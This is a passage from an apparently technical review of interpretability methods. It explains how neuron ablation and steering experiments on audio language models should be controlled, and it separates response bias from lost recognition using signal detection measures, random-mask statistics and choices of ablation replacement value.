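s(n, c) = mean activation for label c − average of its means for the task's other labels.

The activation here is the full product gₙ · vₙ, so the score depends on how strongly a neuron is active. The researchers ranked all neurons twice, once for recordings and once for descriptions, and kept those in the top k of both lists. They selected neurons on about 100 recordings per task and tested on the other 400.

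To test whether a task depends on these neurons, they combined the sets for all its labels and zeroed every neuron in the combined set. They did this for 14 values of k, which produced masks of 2 to about 500,000 neurons. For each task they recorded the onset of decline, the smallest mask at which accuracy had fallen by more than 10 per cent of its original value and stayed that low for all larger masks, so that one chance dip would not count. For a model that starts at 60 per cent, accuracy would have to fall below 54 per cent and stay there.

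The table gives the onset for the neurons' own task and for the average of the other three tasks. The last column shows how often the neurons' own task still declined first when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled test items.

| Task | Model | Onset, own task | Onset, other tasks | Own task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,745 | 36,014 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,973 | 5,973 | 25% |
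| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 984 | 123,275 | 100% |
| Emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,618 | 71,812 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 10,336 | 26,763 | 90% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 5,862 | 180,203 | 100% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1,255 | 264,115 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 317 | 93,948 | 100% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 74,073 | 251,664 | 39% |
| Language | Qwen2.5-Omni | 3,817 | 107,461 | 100% |
| | DeSTA2.5-Audio | 5,430 | 5,430 | 3% |
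| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 19,538 | 102,782 | 100% |

In 10 of the 12 cases, performance declined first on the task whose neurons were deactivated. Both exceptions occurred in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript of any speech. The transcript usually reveals which language the speaker is using, so the model may not need the neurons to identify it. But 94 per cent of the animal recordings produced an empty transcript, so the exception for animal sounds must have another cause.

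Lin and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 new test sets at random from the original items, with some items repeated and others left out, and recomputing the onsets each time. Nine of the ten positive results held in at least 90 per cent of the resamples. The result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 held in only 39 per cent, so counting nine successes is safer than counting ten.

The onsets also exaggerate the difference in damage between tasks. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotions crossed the 10 per cent line with the mask of 1,618 neurons, which lowered it by 13 per cent of its original value. The other tasks needed 44 times as many neurons to reach a 10 per cent drop. But with the 1,618-neuron mask and its two neighbours in the sweep, accuracy on those tasks had already fallen by 3.7 to 7.4 per cent, between a quarter and a little over half of the fall on emotions.

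Several further controls address particular explanations:

- **Random neurons.** Five random sets of each size did much less damage than the selected neurons, which excludes the number of neurons as an explanation. Neurons selected only for their response to audio did about as much damage as the shared ones. The model evidently relies on the shared neurons, but not necessarily more than on others that respond to sound.
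- **Synonyms.** The descriptions contain the label itself, so the neurons might respond to the word "angry". The researchers replaced the labels with synonyms such as "furious" and repeated the selection for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni. The new neurons largely coincided with the old ones, and zeroing them lowered accuracy on emotions by 8 to 16 per cent, compared with 9 to 19 per cent before. This makes the particular word an unlikely explanation, but the neurons could still serve to produce words for anger.
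- **Token positions.** Zeroing neurons everywhere could disrupt how the model reads the question. When the researchers zeroed them only at the audio positions, emotion still declined first, but its onset rose from 1,618 to 12,804 neurons. Disrupted reading therefore can't explain the whole effect, though the smaller masks evidently did part of their damage outside the audio.
- **Parsing.** At the onset for each task, the selected masks produced no unreadable answers, except for gender in Audio Flamingo 3. There they made up 2 per cent of the replies and accounted for 0.8 of the 6.2 points lost.

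The researchers used layer-matched random sets only for steering, not for deactivation. To steer a model, they shifted the shared neurons towards their typical values for a label's written description. Shifting the neurons for "happy" could make Qwen2.5-Omni call every silent recording happy, compared with 45 per cent for the best random set. Many of the emotion neurons are in the last quarter of the layers, but they outperformed random sets with the same layer distribution by almost as much as they outperformed unmatched sets. Layer position therefore does not explain the steering result in that model.

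The main comparison is between tasks. This is an easier contrast than one between emotions, because anger and sadness share a question and a list of options. Lin and colleagues ran a sweep for each label within a task, but only to decide how many neurons to steer.

### How precisely a test set measures a change

If a model gets a proportion p of n items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

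√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 items and 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3.5 points. If researchers tested the masked and unmasked models on different sets of 200 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, as large as the average self-effect in the culture study.

They can do better by giving both models the same items. Only answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, then contribute to the difference. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error is

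√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose that masking the neurons turns 30 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with about 5 if the two runs were treated as independent samples. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of change and ignores the items where nothing changed. If the mask were equally likely to cause either kind of change, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in a thousand cases.

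Pairing helps most when few answers change. In the culture study, a random mask changed 4.7 per cent of Qwen's answers. On 100 questions, that is about five answers, and the standard error of the accuracy change is at most 2.2 points. But one changed answer can shift accuracy by one point, so differences of one or two points between cultures mean very little.

### How many random masks are enough

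Testing on more items doesn't show how much random masks differ from each other. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compares selected neurons with random ones using a paired test on 100 examples. Such a test can show that two particular masks have different effects on examples of this kind, but not that another random mask would behave like the one tested.

Xu's results show that a single random set can be a misleading control. In OLMo 1B, switching off five selected heads lowered accuracy by 32 points on a task that requires working out who received an object. Switching off the first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the contrast as essentially infinite. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Switching off the selected heads still lowered accuracy about five times as much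 as this average.

Even five random masks, as in the emotion study, provide only a weak test against chance. If the selected mask does more damage than all five, the p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is 0.17, because a sixth random mask would also rank first one time in six. Researchers need at least 19 random masks to reach 0.05 by ranking alone.

They can manage with fewer if they assume that random effects follow a normal distribution. For steering, Lin and colleagues took the mean m and standard deviation s of five random sets, on a transformed percentage scale, and computed

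t = (x − m) / (s · √(1 + 1/5)),

where x is the result for the selected neurons. This formula allows for the uncertainty in both m and s. The selected neurons must be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 1.6 if the distribution were known exactly. After correction for 72 tests, 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label passed.

It is risky to assume that the effects of random ablations are normally distributed. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports that a few random masks hit neurons the model depends on heavily, and that the measured spread keeps growing as the researcher draws more masks. If one random mask in twenty does severe damage, there is a 77 per cent chance that a sample of five will include no such mask.

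The paper therefore ranks the damage done by each selected mask against that done by 320 random masks, for each of 16 elements of the programming language Python. At the end of training, eight of the 16 selected masks did more damage than every random mask. This gives each of the eight the smallest possible p-value, 1/321, which is just low enough to remain significant after correction for 16 tests. The main claim combines all 16 elements: 14 selected masks did more damage than the average random one, which would happen with a probability of about 0.002 if each had an even chance.

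### Testing the whole matrix

With 25 cultures there are 600 cross-effects, and about 30 of them would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Researchers who want to interpret individual cells of the matrix need to correct for this. To find out whether masks damage their own classes more than other classes, they can test the whole matrix at once.

A permutation test keeps the accuracy changes fixed and reshuffles which emotion counts as each mask's own. Five emotions can be assigned to five masks in 5! = 120 ways, including the true one. For each assignment, the test computes the average of the cells treated as self-effects minus the average of all other cells. The p-value is the share of assignments whose difference is at least as negative as that of the true assignment. If only the true assignment meets this criterion, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

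Strong masks and fragile classes can't make this test significant by themselves. Every assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and each column. Under the additive model, the mask strengths a(s) and class fragilities b(e) therefore add up to the same total for every assignment, and only the specific effects d(e) can make the sums differ.

With n classes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/n!, which is 0.042 for four classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for two. In the invented matrix with −12 and −2 in the first row and −11 and −3 in the second, the true self-effects add up to −15 and the alternative to −13. The true assignment ranks first, but with only two possible assignments, this would happen half the time by chance. An experiment with two classes therefore needs other evidence, such as a comparison with many random masks.

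Lin and colleagues applied this test to a matrix of overlaps between the neurons for each label in recordings and in text. Matching labels shared significantly more neurons in all nine cases they could test. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the p-value was 0.042, so five of the 120 assignments did at least as well as the true one, counting the true one itself. They could not test gender, which had only two labels.

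The test is insensitive when only one class has a selective mask. If that class is anger, 24 of the 120 assignments still pair the anger mask with anger, and the true assignment may not stand out among them. With 25 cultures, there are too many assignments to list, but a random sample of several thousand is enough.

### A minimum set of controls

For a study of five emotions, a reasonable minimum would be:

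1. Three separate sets of recordings, for selecting neurons, choosing the mask size and testing, and a further test on a different collection.
2. Every mask tested on every emotion, with the full matrix published and a permutation test on it.
3. At least 19 random masks with the same number of neurons in each layer, with the result for each mask shown. Some additional masks should match the size of the removed contribution.
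4. A sweep over mask sizes, with a comparison between masks that do equal general damage.
5. At least 200 test recordings per emotion, with separate counts of answers that became wrong, became right or became unreadable.

At one mask size, the full matrix requires 5,000 answers from the model and the 19 random masks require 19,000. A study that can't run both should prioritize the matrix, because it is the stricter test and requires about a quarter as many answers.

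## Lost recognition or a changed tendency to give an answer

A set of emotion masks could pass all these controls without impairing the recognition of any emotion. Suppose each mask leaves the model's processing of voices intact and only makes the name of its own emotion a less likely answer. Accuracy will fall on that emotion and can rise on the others, so the matrix of accuracy changes will have a clear diagonal. Random masks won't reproduce this pattern, and it will carry over to other collections of recordings because they use the same emotion names as answers.

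The masks in this example change only the model's response bias, but the accuracies alone look like a loss of recognition.

### Discrimination and criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory for experiments in which people report whether they noticed a faint signal. The theory separates discrimination from the criterion. Discrimination is how well a person's impressions distinguish trials with a signal from trials without one, and the criterion is how strong an impression must be before the person says yes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that changing the payoffs in such an experiment shifts the criterion without affecting discrimination, while degrading the stimulus does the reverse.

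In a language model, the impression corresponds to a score that researchers can read off directly. For the question "Is this speaker angry?", it can be the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The model answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold, normally zero. The hit rate H is the share of angry recordings to which it answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other recordings to which it does so. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c):

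d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.841) = 1. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. The criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages, so a positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no".

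Suppose the scores centre on +1 for angry recordings and −1 for others, with a spread of 1. The table compares the effects of a mask that subtracts 1 from every score and a mask that subtracts 1 only from the scores of angry recordings.

| | Average score, angry | Average score, others | Correct on angry | Correct on others | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1 | −1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2 | 0 | 0.92 |
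| 1 subtracted from every score | 0 | −2 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 subtracted from angry scores only | 0 | −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

With the mask in the second row, the model still separates angry recordings from others exactly as well as before, and moving the threshold from 0 to −1 would restore every original answer. Yet the mask's self-effect of −34.1 points and cross-effect of +13.6 would count as an exceptionally selective result. In the third row, the self-effect is the same, but the two groups overlap more, and no threshold can undo this. The best compromise, a threshold of −0.5, classifies 69 per cent of each group correctly.

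The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen angry recording scores higher than a randomly chosen other one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling the groups apart, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. Unlike the formula for d′, the AUC doesn't assume normal distributions with equal spread, which is why Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) preferred it in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*.

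### What the emotion averages add up to

If a mask only moved answers from one emotion to others, gains elsewhere would make up for at least part of the loss on the source emotion. Because the emotion study's five classes were equally large, the change in accuracy over the whole test set is

net change = (self-effect + 4 × average cross-effect) / 5.

The table gives the results of this formula, in percentage points, for the neurons chosen by ConAct. The net changes are not in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, but are calculated from the published averages in the two preceding columns.

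| Model | Intervention | Self-effect | Average cross-effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Deactivation | −13.50 | +1.75 | −1.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | Deactivation | −11.65 | +0.44 | −2.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Deactivation | −14.63 | +0.70 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Steering | +2.73 | −0.60 | +0.07 |
| Kimi-Audio | Steering | +1.94 | −0.39 | +0.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Steering | +3.35 | −0.72 | +0.09 |

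Steering changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points in all three models. (For Kimi-Audio, the published self-cross gap implies a cross-effect of −0.84 instead of −0.39, which would make the net change −0.3.) The gains on the target emotion and the losses on the other four almost cancel, so steering moved answers from some emotions to others without improving recognition on average. The neurons chosen by MAD did little better, with net changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. Moving a well-placed threshold lowers accuracy somewhat, which could hide a slight improvement in discrimination. But the gains of two to three points on the target emotion are not evidence that the model became better at recognizing it.

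Deactivation did reduce overall accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points, while random masks changed it by between −0.5 and +0.3. But the drop was far smaller than the self-effects suggest. In a test with 200 recordings of each emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni's averages correspond to 27 fewer correct answers on the source emotion and 14 more across the other four. The masks also moved many more of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on the MELD recordings than on MSP-Podcast, with hardly any more damage to overall accuracy. The self-cross gap was three times as large on MELD (−23.0 compared with −7.8), but the net changes were almost the same (−1.2 and −1.1).

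These figures are what one would expect from a change in response bias, but they don't prove one, because in a choice among five emotions, a real loss of recognition can also raise accuracy on the other classes. For example, the unaltered model might mistake a sad speaker with a strained voice for an angry one. If ablation destroys the model's ability to detect strain, the score for anger drops on this recording as well, and "sadness" gets the highest score. The model now answers correctly even though it has lost information. Average self-effects and cross-effects can't distinguish this from a constant reduction in the score for anger.

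### Steering compared with a constant

Dong and colleagues measured discrimination and criterion separately when they steered models. They asked models whether an action was warranted, for example using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They derived a direction in the residual stream from a model's "yes" and "no" answers, then added it while the model decided whether to call a software tool in a different test.

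With steering, Mistral Small 24B called the tool in 55 per cent of cases, up from 37 per cent. The criterion moved from +0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Across the five models in this experiment, accuracy never changed by more than four points. The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25 per cent of its original value, so d′ was preserved partly because of how they chose the strengths.

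Dong and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between steering and simply adding a constant to the score of one answer word. Adding a constant can change how often the model gives that answer but can't help it tell the cases apart. They used fifty labelled examples to choose the constant and the strength and direction of steering. The constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test. They steered along a direction in the residual stream instead of scaling selected neurons, so the result may not hold for emotion neurons. Researchers can still use the method as an easy benchmark. If adding a constant to the score for "anger" reproduces the effect of amplifying the anger neurons, that effect is not evidence of better recognition.

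Dong and colleagues also found that the benefit of such a shift depends on how readily the model acted beforehand. They trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, which acted more readily. When a model had been too reluctant to act, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case rose in every comparison, by up to six points. When it had already been too ready to act, that average mostly fell or hardly changed. By the same logic, amplifying anger neurons could raise overall accuracy in a model that says "anger" too rarely and lower it in one that says it too often, without changing discrimination.

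### Decisions about cognitive impairment

The three researchers behind the emotion study and Luqi Sun later measured the two quantities directly in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, October 2026). They used recordings of older people describing a picture of a kitchen scene. The model had to choose between "The speaker is cognitively healthy" and "The speaker is cognitively impaired", given the speech, a transcript, both, or the speech with a transcript that also marked pauses and broken-off words.

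The researchers asked every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averaged the log-odds of "impaired" against "healthy" over the two runs. If a model's preference for the letter A adds a constant to A's score, averaging cancels that constant exactly.

Five of the eight models the researchers tried performed well enough to continue, in twelve combinations of model and input. For each combination, they took 15 recordings per class that the model had classified correctly and with some confidence in both orders. ConAct then selected 0.5 per cent of the neurons for each class, which produced 24 masks. With only two classes, a neuron's score is the difference between its two firing probabilities, and the neuron belongs to the class for which it fires more often.

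Cross-effects are of little use here because any mask that pushes answers towards "impaired" will lower accuracy on healthy speakers and raise it on impaired ones, even if its neurons are unrelated to health. The researchers therefore compared each mask with 20 random masks that matched its number of neurons in every layer. A mask passed if, after correction for multiple tests, it shifted both the average probability of "impaired" and the average log-odds significantly more in the expected direction than its random masks did.

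Seven masks from three of the five models passed. The four strongest shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while their random masks shifted them by at most 0.17 on average. With its mask for "healthy", Kimi-Audio classified as "impaired" 88 per cent of the healthy speakers it had previously classified correctly, compared with 16 per cent with random masks. All four masks also had larger effects than masks of neurons with similar firing probabilities and average activations, so the neurons' activity levels alone don't explain the effects.

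If the study had reported only accuracy, it would have looked as though Kimi-Audio had lost nearly all its ability to recognise a healthy speaker. To find out whether it had, the researchers calculated the AUC on the 107 test recordings before and after ablation. They also calculated how much of the effect a single constant could explain. If d is the change in the log-odds for one recording, this share is

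(average of d)² / average of d².

It is 100 per cent if every recording shifts by the same amount and zero if the shifts cancel out. If one recording shifts by 1 and another by 3, it is 4/5, or 80 per cent. The table gives the results for the four strongest masks.

| Model | Input | Mask | Change in AUC | Average with random masks | Share due to one constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | Speech, annotated transcript | Healthy | −0.059 | +0.002 | 91% |
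| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech | Impaired | −0.040 | −0.003 | 89% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech, transcript | Impaired | +0.001 | +0.003 | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech, transcript | Healthy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 61% |

Two of the masks left the AUC almost unchanged, and the other two reduced it slightly. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the log-odds of the ablated models, 90 to 97 per cent of the decisions matched those of the unaltered model. So most of the large change in Kimi-Audio's answers came from a shift towards "impaired" that affected healthy and impaired speakers alike.

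The effect was not a pure shift, though, because each of the eight masks the researchers analysed this way also changed the order of the recordings more than any of its 20 random masks did. The two falls in AUC were significantly larger than those with random masks. When the researchers resampled the test recordings, neither fall differed significantly from zero after correction, but a test with only 107 recordings can easily miss a small loss. The constant also explained much less in Qwen3-Omni-30B, where its share was only 36 per cent for the "impaired" mask, which was not among the four strongest. Some masks may therefore slightly damage discrimination as well as shift the criterion, and the balance between the two differs between models.

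Other experiments in the study suggest that the neurons affect the decision more than the perception of the voice. Masks selected from speech alone also shifted decisions about transcripts, so their effect can't depend only on how a speaker sounds. In Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o-4.5, ablating neurons only at certain token positions had a larger effect at the question and answer options, which follow the recording or transcript, than at the recording or transcript itself. This is not conclusive, because those later positions also carry information from the recording. Six of seven masks left decisions about speakers' gender unchanged, so the neurons don't shift every decision the model makes.

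Given this result, response bias probably contributes a lot to the emotion results too, because the two experiments used the same selector, mask size and ablation method. They also had two models in common, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, although none of Qwen2.5-Omni's masks passed. The size of the contribution may differ, because choosing among five emotions is a different task from choosing between two diagnoses.

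### Why shuffling the options is not enough

The shuffled options in the emotion study rule out a preference for a particular number. But the prompt that Zhao and colleagues used lists each emotion's name next to its number, so the model could still be biased against choosing anger, whatever its number. If anger is option 4 for one recording and option 2 for the next, a model with this bias will avoid 4 the first time and 2 the second, and its accuracy on angry recordings will fall just as it would with a fixed order.

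The impairment study confirms that balancing the order of the answer options doesn't solve the problem. Averaging over both orders cancelled any constant preference for a letter, but a constant shift towards one diagnosis still accounted for most of the effect of the strongest masks.

A bias can also attach to a word instead of a judgement. To separate these, Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions. "Is using the tool a mistake?" requires the answer "no" from a model that wants the action to go ahead, whereas "Is using the tool a wise choice?" requires "yes". If τ is the model's threshold for the evidence and b its preference for the word "no", the measured thresholds are

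τ + b for the original question
τ − b for the reversed one.

Half the sum of the two gives τ, and half the difference gives b. Most of the 16 models tested needed too much evidence before endorsing an action under both wordings. But in four, nearly all the apparent caution was a preference for "no". One could test an anger mask the same way, by asking both whether the speaker is angry and whether calling the speaker angry would be a mistake.

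The problem mostly doesn't affect the questions that Zhao and colleagues used in the culture study. No single answer is correct for all questions about India, so making one answer less likely can't lower accuracy on the whole class. The mask would have to suppress something the correct answers share. For example, if the correct option were often the only one with an Indian name, a model that avoided such names could score lower on India without having lost any knowledge.

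The cross-effects are consistent with this difference between the tests. With ConAct, they averaged between −0.6 and −0.7 points in the culture study's three models, while all three averages in the emotion study were positive. Performance on other cultures did not rise when performance on the source culture fell. A self-effect of −5 points on culture may therefore be better evidence of lost ability than one of −13 points on emotion.

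### Measuring the two separately

The simplest remedy is to publish the full confusion matrix for every mask, showing how often the model gave each answer for each class. Suppose an unaltered model answers "anger" for 160 of 200 angry recordings and 80 of 800 others, which gives a d′ of 2.1. With the anger mask, the hits fall to 120. If the false alarms fall to about 25, d′ is still 2.1 and the change is consistent with a pure shift of the criterion. If they fall only to 60, d′ is 1.7, and the model has become worse at distinguishing anger from the other classes. Published accuracies can't be used to distinguish these cases because they omit which wrong answers the model gave.

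Researchers who can read the model's probabilities should also report the AUC. In the five-way emotion test, the natural score is the log-odds of "anger" against the other four options together. A mask that adds a constant to the model's raw score for "anger" shifts these log-odds by that constant on every recording, so the AUC stays the same. Researchers can compute the AUC without additional runs if they save the probabilities of all five options along with the answer.

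Another approach is to ask questions in which the target label is not an option. For recordings of other emotions, one can remove "anger" from the list of answers and run the test with and without the mask. If the anger mask raised accuracy on sadness only by preventing false "anger" answers, the gain should disappear. To test angry recordings, one can pair each with a non-angry one and ask which speaker sounds angrier. The correct answer is "first" or "second", so a lower general tendency to answer "anger" favours neither. If the model always chose the recording with the higher anger score, its expected accuracy over such pairs would equal the AUC.

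The fourth remedy is to correct the threshold and test the masked model again. Jang and colleagues did this in a study of whether models apply a user's stored preferences only where they are appropriate. A model's scores shifted towards "apply" when the prompt also asked it to write a reply to the user. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in 11 of them the change in AUC was within measurement noise. The researchers estimated the average shift on separate data and subtracted it from every score. After this correction, Ministral 3 8B rejected 71 per cent of the inappropriate preferences in one dataset, up from 15 per cent.

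Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, offer a version for tests with several options. They calculate each option's average log-probability on a calibration set in which every option is correct equally often, then subtract that average from the option's log-probability in the test. About 100 calibration questions were enough. On one set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59 to 88 per cent. Response bias alone can thus lower measured accuracy by 29 points, twice the average self-effects in the emotion study.

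To apply this to emotion masks, researchers would have to average over emotions instead of option numbers, because the numbers change with every recording. They would also need new constants for every mask. Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections transferred between models, or between prompt formats, only about 10 per cent of the time. If the self-effect disappears after the correction, the mask had mainly changed the response bias. If ablation has destroyed the evidence for anger, the correction will bring back "anger" answers, but many will be for the wrong recordings.

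Even a loss of discrimination in a model's answers doesn't show that the information is gone from the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. A shifted criterion can't explain this, because it would shift the answers for all texts alike. The information was in the activations, but the models failed to use it or used it in the wrong direction.

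Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the activations that remain after ablation. In the impairment study, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from the unaltered models. Classifiers that used only the selected neurons reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But classifiers that used the same number of random neurons did about as well, and one that only counted words and word pairs in the transcript reached 0.91. Because the information is spread so widely, switching off 0.5 per cent of the neurons is unlikely to have removed it.

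## How the rest of the network reacts to missing neurons

When information about a class such as anger is spread over many neurons, the effect of ablating a few of them depends on what the others do. Ablation can therefore make the masked neurons seem more or less important than they are. It can give later layers input of a kind they rarely receive, and the model may then recognise anger less well even if the masked neurons carried no information about it. Later layers may also make up for the loss, so that accuracy holds even though the model normally uses the masked neurons.

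### What to put in a neuron's place

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on angry recordings and 2.5 on all others. Setting it to zero removes this difference, but it also gives later layers a value that no recording produces.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model treat the input like a different one or puts it into a state that never occurred in training. How much spoofing an ablation causes depends on the replacement value:

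| Method | Replacement | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | How well does the model perform without the neuron's term in the sum? |
| Mean | Average over a dataset | 3 | How much does the neuron's variation around its average matter? |
| Resampled | Value from a random other input | 5 or 2.5, with probabilities 1/5 and 4/5 | How much does it matter that the value belongs to this input? |
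| Counterfactual | Value from a matched input without the relevant feature | 2.5 on angry recordings | What does the neuron's response to that feature contribute? |
| Optimal | Constant with which the ablated model does best | Depends on later layers | How well could the model do without information from the neuron? |

In the example, the average squared distance between the neuron's real value and its replacement is 10 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. For zero ablation, 9 of the 10 comes from removing the neuron's average value of 3, which is the same for every recording and so carries no information about emotion.

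The optimal constant would be the average, 3, if the model's error grew with the squared distance, or the median, 2.5, if it grew with the distance itself. Real networks follow neither rule exactly, so researchers have to search for the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the error on separate data no longer falls.

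Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. This is because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do better on average than its best member. Any damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation beyond that caused by the optimal constant must therefore be due to spoofing.

They measured this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the error 11 per cent as much as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component thus came from spoofing. However, these components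 are much larger than a neuron, and the result comes from one task.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a much smaller difference between zero and mean ablation. When they ablated a random half of the neurons inside Mistral 7B's attention heads, the share of correctly predicted tokens fell from 60 per cent to 48 per cent with zeros and 50 per cent with means. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. Resampling lowered the share much further, to between 18 and 27 per cent, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. The method that distorts a model least therefore depends on how the ablated neurons' activations are distributed, which researchers can check before choosing one.

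Mean ablation of a SwiGLU neuron should replace the product gₙ · vₙ with its average, not just the gate. If only the gate is fixed at its average, the neuron still writes to the residual stream in proportion to vₙ, which varies with the input.

### Why comparing classes does not solve the problem

Spoofing probably damages the source class more than the others, so it would not cancel out in the self-cross gap. The selector picks neurons that are more active on the source class, so zeroing them causes a larger disturbance there. In the example, zeroing the neuron lowers its activation by 5 on angry recordings and by only 2.5 on the others. The sadness mask would likewise disturb sad recordings more. This could produce a clear diagonal in the matrix that would be significant in a permutation test and that random masks would not reproduce.

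Mean ablation keeps the neuron within its normal range but has its own bias. The average of 3 is much closer to 2.5, the value for other emotions, than to 5, the value for anger. Later layers that use the neuron as a sign of anger would receive a weak signal on every recording, so the model might develop a response bias against answering "anger". A replacement value of 3.75, halfway between the two, would shift the activation by the same amount in both groups.

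*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) expresses a replacement value v as a dose, 2(m − v)/Δ. If we take m to be the midpoint between the example neuron's typical values for anger and for other emotions, and Δ to be the distance between those values, then replacing the anger value with the value for other emotions is a dose of 1. Mean ablation is a dose of 0.6 and zero ablation is a dose of 3, so zeroing the neuron does much more than remove the sign of anger.

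The dataset used to compute the replacement value also matters. The average over angry recordings alone is 5, and substituting 5 changes nothing on those recordings. A constant optimised only on angry recordings could be even more misleading, because it might be the value that most strongly promotes the answer "anger", which would hide the self-effect completely. Researchers should therefore compute one replacement value from a balanced set of all classes and use it for every evaluation class.

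Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined a model's internals for signs of malfunction. They disturbed one name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, either by adding random noise to its input vector or by replacing it with the other name. In undisturbed sentences, the attention heads that copy the answer gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. When the name was replaced, these heads behaved normally and attended to the name that was correct in the altered sentence. When noise was added, they gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other.

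Zhang and Nanda then restored the original values of the heads that guide this attention. This fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name in the replacement condition, but only about half of it in the noise condition. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. They warn that ablation can do the same, and recommend taking replacement values from matched inputs whenever possible. For an angry recording, the matched input could be the same speaker saying the same sentence calmly.

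### Normalisation

Even if no later neuron changes, removing a contribution to the residual stream affects the contributions that remain. Before a transformer converts the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens (logits), it divides the vector by a number S proportional to its length. If ablation shortens the vector, S falls to S′, and everything left in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate a component with no other downstream effects:

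Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect, the amount the component itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the component adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the component changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half its contribution. If S/S′ were 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.225, and the component would appear to have been lowering it.

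Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

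The division in the final normalisation layer can't change which answer scores highest, because it scales all the scores by the same factor, but it can change perplexity and log-odds. Earlier normalisation can also change the answer, because it alters the input to every later block. Researchers can test how much of an effect is due to normalisation by repeating the ablation with each scaling factor fixed at its value from the unaltered run.

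### Small sets of neurons that disable a model

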